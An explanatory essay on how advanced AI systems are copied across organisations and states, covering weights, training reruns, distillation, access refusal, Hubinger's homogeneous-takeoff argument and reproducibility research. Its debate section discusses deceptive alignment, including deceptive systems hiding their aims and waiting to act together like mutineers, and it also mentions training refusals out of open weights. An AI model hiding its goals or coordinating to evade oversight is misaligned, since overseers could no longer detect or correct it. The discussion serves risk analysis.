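# Copying an advanced AI system across organisations and states: reused weights, repeated training runs, and refused access

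## What can be copied: weights, training runs, methods and outputs

An advanced AI system consists largely of computer files, so a second company or country can in principle run an exact duplicate of it. More loosely, copying also includes repeating the process that produced the system, building something similar by the same method, or training a new system to imitate the old one's answers. Copying affects *homogeneity*, which is how similar the AI systems in use at one time are in a stated respect, such as their files, their method of construction or their *alignment* (how far a system pursues what its developers or users intend). If every later developer bought or copied the first advanced system, all their systems would share any fault in its alignment. If rivals refuse to share, or refuse to use what others share, each has to build its own system, and the faults may differ.

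### How developers make a large model

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, many of which also handle images. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers it has learned, which developers store as files.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first gather and clean the training data. During *pretraining*, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Pretraining a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base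 model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Developers then use *fine-tuning* to train the existing weights further for a narrower purpose or a different behaviour. They can give the model worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or let it attempt tasks and reward good attempts (reinforcement learning). They judge the attempts using human judgement or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer.

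The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Beijing company Moonshot AI built a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Moonshot pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. It then fine-tuned the model on material that included tens of thousands of synthetic examples of tool use, and applied reinforcement learning across mathematics, coding and other tasks. Moonshot released two sets of weights, one from the end of pretraining and one from the end of the whole process.

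A *training run* is one execution of the process that produces weights from data, code, settings and computation. The *recipe* is the method of the run. It consists of the architecture (the layout of the calculation before any training), the mix of data, the settings and the order of the stages. The Kimi Team published much of its recipe. The learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, stayed at 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens after a short warm-up and then fell tenfold over the next 5.5 trillion. Each batch contained 67 million tokens. Another laboratory could use those settings with its own data and produce a different set of weights.

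### The size of the file

A model's file size in bytes is its number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. One trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each and 2 terabytes at 16 bits. The memory reported for K2 is consistent with this calculation. During training, its 16-bit weights took up about 2.1 terabytes of memory, and a 32-bit working buffer with the same number of values took up another 4.2. The Kimi Team gives the total as approximately 6 terabytes.

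Newer models store each parameter in fewer bits. Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3* in July 2026, and its model card (the description that accompanies the files) lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which should take up 1.4 terabytes. The software developer Simon Willison put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The excess is probably scaling factors that the 4-bit format needs, plus some parts of the model stored at higher precision. K3 therefore takes up less disk space than K2 does at 16 bits, even though it has nearly three times as many parameters.

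A line that carries one gigabit per second moves 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours. Inside Moonshot's own cluster, where connections are far faster, sending a complete new set of K2's weights to all the machines took under 30 seconds. Pretraining, by comparison, takes weeks or months. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights combine the results of the computation, data and improvements in method that went into a model, and that someone who obtains them needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture may even be recoverable from the structure of the weights.

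Frontier models are still large enough that RAND counts their size as a help to defenders, because terabytes of data leaving a company's network are easier to notice than an engineer leaving with knowledge of a method.

### What the file leaves out

Anyone can download K3, but running it first requires a rack of expensive chips. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides much of its calculation among many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 16 of 896, so each token involves 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different sub-networks. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a setup of 16 Nvidia data-centre chips with about 2.3 terabytes of combined memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service, according to Hyperstack,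 a company that rents out such hardware.

Serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, is a smaller gap. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot's guidance is to use vLLM, SGLang or TokenSpeed. The download page gives the few commands that start the first two. Someone who took the weights of an unpublished model with an unfamiliar architecture would have to write the serving software.

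Most commercial products also wrap the model in tools such as web search, memory and a program that lets it carry out long tasks. The Safety Report distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Moonshot says K3 works best with its own coding program, Kimi Code, but the figures on its model card show little loss without it. On one coding test, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a rival program. On another, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. The 67.3 comes from the first test's official leaderboard, and the other three scores are Moonshot's own measurements. Two coding tests are limited evidence, but they suggest that a copier can replace the coding program without much trouble.

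Copying a model's weights does not copy its supplier's safety filters either. Under *hosted access*, customers use a model on its supplier's computers, through an app or a programming interface (API), and never receive the weights, so the supplier can screen inputs and outputs. Moonshot encountered this screening when it tested its competitors' hosted models on 80 coding tasks, some related to cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 under its cyber guard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and went to a "fallback" on 13 more, which apparently means that a different model took over. Fine-tuning also builds some refusals into the weights, and these are copied with them. Whoever holds the weights can train those refusals away, and the Safety Report notes that the safeguards of downloadable models are easier to remove.

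Finally, a copied weights file does not receive the supplier's updates. A supplier keeps improving its hosted system through further fine-tuning and links to fresh databases, while the holder of a copy must do that work itself or fall behind. The advantage of holding a copy is that nobody can recall it.

### Five ways to obtain a system's abilities

The table lists the types of copy from most to least exact. Hosted access comes last because the customer uses the original system but doesn't hold a copy of it.

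| Method | What the copier must hold | What it gets | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the weights | The file, the architecture, chips to run it | An exact duplicate of the model | The holder, until the file is out |
| Repeat the run | Code, data, settings, random seed, chips for training | At best the same weights | The developer, by withholding code or data; a state that controls the chips |
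| Follow the recipe | The method, data of its own, chips for training | A different model of similar ability | A state that controls the chips; hardly anyone else once the method is known |
| Distil from outputs | Answers from the original, a model of its own to train | A partial imitation | The supplier, by closing accounts |
| Rent hosted access | An account | Use of the original, with its tools and filters | The supplier, at any time; the user's own government |

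Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so copying them involves no theft, though the training data and full recipe are usually not published. After publication, the developer can restrict use of the weights only by legal means. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone run, modify and resell the model, but a business that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Willison points out that the K2 licence, a year earlier, required only a visible credit from very large users. K3's licence exempts purely internal use from its extra conditions, so a foreign ministry could run the model on its own machines for its own staff without anyone's agreement, and the developer would not find out. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a 2024 assessment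 by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that American developers cannot tell when or how other states use published weights for military research.

Repeating a run requires much more. The copier needs the original code, the data in the original order and the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights. Even then, small differences in the arithmetic can make two runs diverge. Few developers publish enough for anyone to try. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one release that comes close, with the weights, training configurations, data mixtures and training code of a language model trained from scratch on AMD chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, and K2 is 65 times as large. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights along with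 a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. The report and infrastructure help a rival follow the method, but repeating the run would also require the data.

Competitors commonly follow one another's recipes. The Kimi Team says that K2's architecture is similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which another Chinese company built. Both models have 61 layers, but K2 has 384 experts where DeepSeek-V3 has 256, and half as many attention heads (the parts that relate one token to others). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had applied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to their own models, with similar performance. The recipe is the hardest of these things to keep secret, because many staff need to know it and it takes up little space. A team that follows a recipe must still pay for the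 computation of a full training run.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can be very cheap. The Safety Report cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems, and it warns that the technique can spread advanced abilities even when the teacher's weights are secret. That number slightly understates what is needed, because the student in such a case is already a capable model that someone paid to pretrain. Distillation also needs an existing teacher, so it can narrow the gap with the best current system but cannot by itself surpass it. The student learns from the collected outputs, so a useful skill or safeguard that never appears in them may not carry over.

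A supplier that rents out access to a model keeps control over who uses it. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-affiliated groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations. It said this would have been impossible if the groups had held the weights on their own hardware. The supplier has less control when the weights are public. On the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. A customer that Moonshot turned away could go to another host.

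### Refusing to supply and refusing to accept

A system may fail to spread because its holder refuses to supply it or because the would-be user refuses to accept it, even for free. A company may not want a competitor to have its main product, or may fear misuse. A government may impose an *export control*, a legal requirement to get the state's permission before transferring technology to foreigners. On the user's side, a ministry may suspect a *backdoor*, behaviour that someone has built into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. It may not want its questions to pass through a rival state's computers. Or it may want *sovereign AI*, which a state can build or run without depending on a foreign supplier. Downloaded foreign weights let a state run a system independently but not build one, and whether that is enough is a political choice.

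Refusal to supply and suspicion of the supplier affect the five methods differently. Refusal works best against taking the weights and renting access, because the supplier can guard a file or close an account, and worst against following a published recipe. Suspicion is more warranted with an exact duplicate, which includes anything its maker hid in the original, than with a recipe, because a state that follows one with its own data and staff has much less to fear from the people who wrote it. Hosted access faces both obstacles, since the supplier can cut it off and can also read what the user types.

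A buyer that is refused access to a model can look for another supplier, collect the model's outputs, steal its weights or pay for a training run. Easier access doesn't help a government that distrusts the weights. It needs a way to check what they will do, or a model of its own.

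## The argument that rivals would buy or copy the first advanced system

In December 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argued that most organisations would never need to build their own advanced AI system. MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, summarised his argument in its newsletter as a claim that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems would probably be very similar to each other. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

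Hubinger was writing about *takeoff*, the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. Researchers had mostly debated how fast takeoff would be and whether progress would come smoothly or in jumps. He thought homogeneity mattered more than either and could vary independently of both. For example, he found it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow, smooth and spread across many organisations, and that they would all use systems with much the same structure and alignment.

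### Why later systems would resemble the first

Hubinger expected the first advanced system to need far more computation to train than to run. Its developer would therefore finish training with enough chips to run many copies, which would be much cheaper than training a new model for each application. Even if the economy relied on many specialised AI services instead of one general system, he expected companies to make most of them by fine-tuning existing models.

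Other organisations would not already own a system and would face the same costs to build one. Hubinger thought most of them would find it far cheaper to buy, license or otherwise use a copy of the first.

He allowed for exceptions, such as a state that worries about the security implications of relying on another state's AI. Such a state would train its own system, but he expected it to do so "in basically the exact same way" as the first developer. A failed training run would be very expensive, so the safest choice would be to repeat what had already worked. Even a developer willing to take more risk would draw on the same earlier work and probably end up with something similar.

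Hubinger argued that the similarity would then last. If developers used the first system to help build the next, and it was reasonably good at alignment work, the second system would have similar alignment. If they built the next system without its help, they would still be using similar techniques. Fine-tuning the old system into the new one would preserve even more of the similarity. Eventually training would become cheap enough for smaller and more reckless organisations, but he expected the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that the newcomers' systems would pose little danger.

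A rival that buys the first system gets its faults too, but a state that repeats the training method gets new weights. Whether those weights have the same faults depends on how far the method determines them. The argument is therefore weakest for the rivals that most need to build their own systems.

### The cost of training against the cost of running

The cost premise can be checked with a standard approximation. Processing a token, called a forward pass, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

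Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the computation used for one training run could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. This also holds for mixture-of-experts models if N counts only the parameters active for each token.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵.
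- Writing one token takes 2 × 100 billion operations, or 200 billion.
- The training computation could therefore generate 60 trillion tokens.
- One copy writing 50 tokens a second would take about 38,000 years to produce them.

If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could in principle run about 140,000 copies at once at that speed. The computation used to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens could generate 46.5 trillion tokens, which would take one copy about 29,000 years to write. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would take only 1/20,000 of the computation used in the original run.

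The calculation underestimates the computing resources needed to run a model in some ways. It counts only arithmetic, but chips running a model often have to wait for data from memory. They must fetch weights for every token they generate, and each copy generates its tokens one after another, whereas in training the chips can process many tokens of a text at once. Operators recover much of this loss by serving many users together, but the chips still tend to do less useful arithmetic per second than in training. Each input token also takes about 2N operations, and a coding assistant may process far more text than it generates. Long documents add further work that the formula leaves out, and a model that reasons at length may generate thousands of tokens before it gives a short answer.

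Counting other costs that the formula omits would strengthen Hubinger's argument. The formula covers one successful pretraining run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, data, salaries and later reinforcement learning. These make the first copy more expensive without adding to the cost of the second.

A more serious limit is that a popular service can generate so many tokens that running the model takes as much computation as training it. At a trillion tokens a day, the example model would reach that point in 60 days. Over its lifetime, a successful model may well cost more to run than to train. Most customers can ignore this, because each compares the cost of a new training run only with the cost of its own use.

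Suppose a supplier charges customers twice what it pays for computation. A customer that trained an equivalent model would still pay to run it, so it would save only the supplier's mark-up, which is worth 2N operations per token. If an operation costs the same in training as in use, the customer recovers the cost of its training run after 3D tokens. In the example, a company that uses a billion tokens a day would take 164 years to break even, while one that uses a trillion a day would take 60 days.

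On cost alone, Hubinger was right about almost every ordinary customer. The exceptions are organisations with enormous demand, such as a technology company serving hundreds of millions of people, and these are also the most likely competitors. The calculation also depends on the first developer being willing to sell, and Hubinger gave no reason why a developer would supply its direct rivals.

### What would follow if the systems were alike

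Hubinger thought that in a homogeneous takeoff, the important AI systems would probably either all be aligned to about the same degree or all be misaligned. This would make it less likely that people with aligned systems would lose a contest against a group of misaligned ones. It would also make the first system's alignment critical even if progress were slow, because developers could not count on correcting a fault in later systems that were likely to share it.

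One critic replied that this last point partly undermines the premise. If developers can find and fix faults in deployed systems, alignment will improve over time rather than stay the same. Hubinger answered that many organisations would probably keep copying what others had done even after it proved unsafe.

He also expected similar AI systems to cooperate easily, especially if they shared most of their weights. That would reduce the risk of disasters in which several AI systems fail to coordinate, or make threats while bargaining and then carry them out. The critic objected that humans are very similar and still fight. Even identical systems can have incompatible goals if their preferences refer to themselves or to the people they serve. For example, two copies of a negotiating program would seek different prices if one worked for the buyer and the other for the seller.

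Hubinger accepted that aligned systems would take on the conflicting interests of their users. His main point was that people with aligned AI would never have to bargain with a misaligned system, where he saw most of the danger. He expected bargaining between groups of people, each with AI assistants, to go better because people are less likely to carry out extreme threats. Another commenter pointed out that similarity could also make bargaining more dangerous, because systems with similar designs might more easily verify each other's commitments. This would help them keep agreements but also make their threats more credible.

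The longest dispute was about warning signs. Hubinger was worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to hide a different goal. A lone deceptive system might have to act before it was ready, because its developer was about to replace it or another AI might act first. If it failed, people would learn of the danger. But if all the deceptive systems had similar goals, a replacement would probably share them, so the systems could wait until they were able to act together.

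The critic thought this required a sudden jump in ability, because if AI systems improve gradually, some should attempt deception while they are still bad at it, just as people deceive one another without being able to take over the world. A commenter who sided with Hubinger compared the situation to a mutiny. Discontent on a ship can build gradually, but sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may see no sign of trouble beforehand. The comparison holds only if AI systems become good at hiding their aims and judging their chances before they become able to win.

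They disagreed partly because they used the word "warning" differently. The critic included deception that researchers catch during training, because it could persuade experts, while Hubinger meant obvious harm by a deployed system. The critic eventually estimated the probability of warnings of different sizes, assuming that progress was smooth and that nobody had solved the problem before AI systems could do damage on the scale in question. The estimates were 95% for minor harm that mostly damaged users' trust in a company, 60% for major harm that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

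### Alike in what respect?

The same critic thought it was misleading to call a takeoff homogeneous without saying what was homogeneous. The arguments from cost and caution suggest that developers will use similar algorithms, but Hubinger also needed the claim that similar algorithms lead to similar alignment. The critic expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, and fine-tuning data to differ a great deal because companies would adapt their systems to different tasks.

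Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do all the tasks its users need, further fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does. He argued that this would not change whether the system was trying to do that task or pursuing something else. The critic asked whether this was true of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Hubinger said he had in mind systems that pursue a fairly coherent objective of their own, and that he was quite uncertain. Much of the argument therefore depends on what large models become as they improve, which is an open question. The critic also expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but thought this would happen because people would work to align them.

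*Should attention be all we need?* (2022), a paper on the ethics of uniformity in machine learning, distinguishes foundation models from transformers. A *foundation model* is trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. A *transformer* is an architecture used in most of today's language models. Most foundation models are transformers, but AlphaFold is a transformer built only to predict protein structures. Two laboratories can therefore share an architecture without sharing a model. The paper also discusses Bommasani and colleagues' account of how deep learning marginalised other methods from about 2015. Developers could converge on deep learning without buying each other's weights. This convergence supports Hubinger's expectation that competitors will build in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence that their systems will share an alignment.

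Another commenter expected the learning algorithms to be similar but the trained models to differ. The commenter suspected that fine-tuning could produce more or less a different model, and asked whether anything would stop someone from fine-tuning an aligned system into a misaligned one. People have removed refusals from open-weight models, which shows that two systems can start from identical weights and behave differently in ways that matter for safety. This doesn't settle whether the same methods would remove a deeper goal of the kind Hubinger feared.

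This commenter also expected other developers to repeat even a very expensive training run once they had seen it work, because they would know that some version of the method succeeds, which the first developer had to pay to find out. Hubinger had allowed for such competitors, but if there are many of them, fewer systems will share the same weights, and his conclusion will depend more on how similar repeated runs are. He thought that misaligned goals would also be similar, because training would favour the same simple substitutes for what developers wanted. Statistical work from around the same time gives him some indirect support, since it found that, beyond a certain size, the predictions of separately trained networks differ less as the networks get larger.

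Competitors might also copy the profitable parts of a system and, if they were in a hurry, skip any alignment work that did nothing for everyday performance. Hubinger answered that anyone building an AI system would want it aligned, and that copying an existing alignment method would be the easiest and safest way to do it. This answer is more convincing for faults that annoy customers than for faults that appear rarely or late. It also assumes that the second developer knows what the first one did. Even careful developers may want different behaviour, so a Chinese ministry and an American company could each align a system with its own intentions and end up with systems that conflict.

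The commenter who used the mutiny comparison also offered fighter aircraft as evidence that rivals converge. Most First World War fighters were biplanes with fabric over a light frame. By the Second World War, the British Spitfire, the German Me 109 and the Japanese Zero were all metal monoplanes with a single powerful engine. Their differences mattered to pilots, but they were alike in most other respects. The commenter thought AI systems this similar would be similar enough for Hubinger's conclusions to hold.

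Someone else replied that the result depends on what one compares. Fighter aircraft resemble one another, but vehicles in general vary enormously. If AI takes the form of many specialised systems, a chatbot and a program that makes financial decisions may have quite different faults, and a failure in one could serve as a warning about the other. Another counterexample offered was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It developed two types of bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work, and both did.

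The aircraft comparison is good evidence that competitors who face the same physics and the same opponents arrive at similar designs. It is less useful for alignment, because aircraft like the Spitfire and the Me 109 had no intentions of their own, and countries with almost identical aircraft used them against each other.

### Two Soviet copies

The Soviet Union of the 1940s is a closer test of Hubinger's claim about states. It twice copied a proven American weapon even though its own engineers already had other designs.

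During the Second World War, the United States refused a Soviet request for B-29s, its most advanced heavy bombers. In the second half of 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It also kept the aircraft.

Andrei Tupolev's design bureau was already working on a four-engined bomber when Stalin ordered it in June 1945 to copy the B-29 instead. A new Soviet airframe would still have needed pressurised cabins, remote-controlled gun turrets and electronics that Soviet industry had little experience of making. Having a complete, working aircraft to copy settled hundreds of design decisions and gave each factory an example to match. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, then measured and reproduced its components.

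The Soviet engineers copying the B-29 could not reproduce everything. American manufacturers used aluminium sheet measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose new thicknesses and check the effect on strength and weight. They used a Soviet engine, and production aircraft carried Soviet cannon instead of the American machine guns. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, a little under two years after Stalin's order, and entered service in 1949. The B-29 itself had first flown about two years after the American order for prototypes in August 1940. Copying gave the Soviet Union confidence in the result, but it saved little time between the order and the first flight.

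The first Soviet atomic bomb followed a similar pattern. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists had ideas for a better bomb, but Lavrentiy Beria, who supervised the project for Stalin, wanted the first one to follow the American design because it had already worked. A failed test would have been a political disaster and would have wasted plutonium that the country had only just managed to produce.

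Even with the description, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a production reactor and a chemical plant to produce plutonium, and make the bomb's components to very fine tolerances with its own materials. Beria suspected that the Americans might have planted false information, and Soviet scientists checked what they received with their own calculations and experiments. The production reactor started up only in mid-1948, and the first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, four years after the project became a full-scale national effort. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its start in 1942 to its first test.

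Both cases support Hubinger's claim about caution. A state that deeply distrusted its rival still chose the rival's method over its own, because it knew the method worked and could not risk a failure. The cases fit less well with his claim that similarity lasts. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested an improved bomb of its own design, which was lighter than the first and had nearly twice the yield, and in 1953 it tested a thermonuclear design of its own. Tupolev's bureau kept some features of the B-29 in its later bombers, including the width of the fuselage, but within a few years it was building very different aircraft. Two known cases of copying also cannot show how often states copy.

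The reason for copying a rival's design closely may be weaker in AI. Developers test settings on small models before a large run, and they save the weights at intervals so they can go back if something goes wrong. A mistake can still waste weeks of computation, but it seldom destroys everything a project has made, as a failed bomb test would have. A state with enough chips can therefore risk changing more of its rival's recipe than Tupolev could of the B-29.

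## Repeating a training run: what the attempts produced

A rival that cannot get a developer's weights may still know how the developer trained the model. Hubinger expected such a rival to repeat what had worked and end up with a system whose goals resembled the original's. Researchers have since repeated training runs in several ways, from exact repetition on a few chips to rebuilding a large model from a published paper. The resulting models mostly reach similar test scores, but they often differ in their individual answers, including in which requests they refuse.

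### Why the same inputs produce different weights

Computers keep most of the numbers in a model to a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 plus 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

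Training involves many long sums, which chips split into parts to finish faster. In some operations, each core of a chip adds its part to the total as soon as that part is ready, so the order of addition can change between two runs on the same machine. *DASH* (2026) reports resulting differences of around 0.0001 in the gradients, which the training software uses to adjust the weights.

Equipment also changes the order in which numbers are added. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that different chips have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so software divides the same sum differently on each. Batch size and the number of chips in the cluster can also change the division. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, split an 8-billion-parameter model across four chips instead of two and found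 that some of its predictions changed before they had trained it. The change affected 18 times as many predictions with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Chips from different makers also round some intermediate results differently, so AMD and Nvidia chips can produce different results even when they add in the same order.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so even a difference in the last digit affects everything that follows. According to earlier work reviewed in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models.

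### What an exact repeat costs

Srivastava and her co-authors designed a way for a customer to check that a contractor had trained a model honestly and not planted a backdoor. An auditor repeats the training and compares the weights. Both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally a result falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit values that one chip would round it up and another down. The contractor therefore logs its rounding, and the auditor follows the log in these cases.

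The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip for an image model with 23 million parameters and a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. Training took the contractor 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The experiments did not cover training spread across many chips.

The log would also become unmanageable in a large run. For GPT-2, it took up at least 18 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2 would exceed 500 petabytes, even if K2 were as small as GPT-2. A rival would also need the original developer to hand over the log, which is a more basic problem.

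*CertiSum* needs no log because it makes the sums exact. Products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit total can usually hold their sum without rounding, whatever order they are added in. The software checks where this is certain and uses a slower exact method elsewhere. In 200 steps of training, Rhyner and colleagues got identical results for an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD and Nvidia chips. This was a short test compared with Kimi K2's pretraining, which its batch size implies took about 230,000 steps. In tests on AMD chips with larger inputs, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training but was still faster than 16-bit training. An earlier system, OPEN-1B, could also repeat a run across different hardware, but it took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as normal 16-bit training.

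Some developers want exact repeats for their own purposes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model series, describes training software that gives the same result bit for bit, with what the company calls minimal overhead. DeepSeek wanted this mainly to trace hardware faults and sudden jumps in the training error.

Rounding also affects models after training. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, put the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, on a setting that should always pick the most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of the sums and therefore the rounding. When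 the company kept the order constant, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted this approach and extended it to reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining slowdown at about 34% and calls exact repetition "a *tractable engineering problem*". The experiments support this for a developer that wants others to be able to repeat its work. But a rival working from a published method, without the data or the original software, will get different weights.

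### Fifty small models that differ only by chance

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much those different weights matter by retraining five small open language models from the Pythia family, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained nine more versions of each, making 50 runs including the originals. All the runs used the same code, settings and collection of English text. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and how the software shuffled the documents and packed them into batches. Each run took 143,000 steps, and the team saved the weights at 154 points in each.

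At each model size, nearly all the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions and improved at about the same points in training. They also developed internal representations of grammar and meaning at similar times.

Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, chance alone gives 25% agreement, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Kappa had been higher, at about 0.7, near step 1,000. The researchers suspect this was because all the models were still choosing the same wrong default answers.

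In two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, training error jumped and final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics calculated from these runs' weights became abnormal long before their test scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final scores reliably. They found no such outliers at the smaller sizes. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but a copier that could make only one run at this size, and did not intervene, would have taken a real risk of getting a bad model.

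*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five of the ten seeds at each size more closely. It measured the difference between two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over every possible next token s of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)), where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities the two models assign to s. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical.

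The models became alike very early in training, when they had learned little more than how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though all were getting better at predicting text. The larger models later became slowly more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was strongest on common words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, the models ended training further apart than they had begun, so an average over ordinary text would overstate their similarity.

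### Rebuilding GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Pythia runs used the original data, which competitors rarely have. In a 2020 paper, OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, its main settings and a description of the mix of texts it was trained on, but did not release the texts or the weights. In 2022 Meta tried to match GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which had the same number of parameters, 175 billion, but was trained on Meta's own collection of books, web pages and Reddit conversations.

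Meta also published the team's logbook, which shows how far a large run can depart from its plan. Training took about two months on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the training error shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier set of saved weights and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of the gradients. They tried a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. Someone repeating the run from Meta's original settings would have met different failures and had to make different repairs.

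OPT-175B came close to GPT-3 on most standard language tests and fell behind on a few. On a test of offensive language, it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3. Meta's researchers suspected that the unmoderated social media text in their training data was the cause. If they were right, this difference, which mattered for safety, came from a gap in the published recipe for GPT-3.

DeepSeek-R1 was an easier target because DeepSeek published the weights. Its January 2025 paper also explained how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make its DeepSeek-V3 base model reason at length before answering. The paper described the rewards and the order of the stages but left out many of the settings, and DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. Within days Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, started a public project called Open-R1 to reconstruct what was missing.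 Hugging Face planned to distil R1's answers into smaller models, then repeat the reinforcement learning, and finally take a base model through the whole sequence.

The project distilled R1 by using it to write hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions of this kind scored about as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of similar size. This was the project's best-known result, and it depended on access to R1. The project's 2025 releases did not include a full-size R1 rebuilt from DeepSeek-V3.

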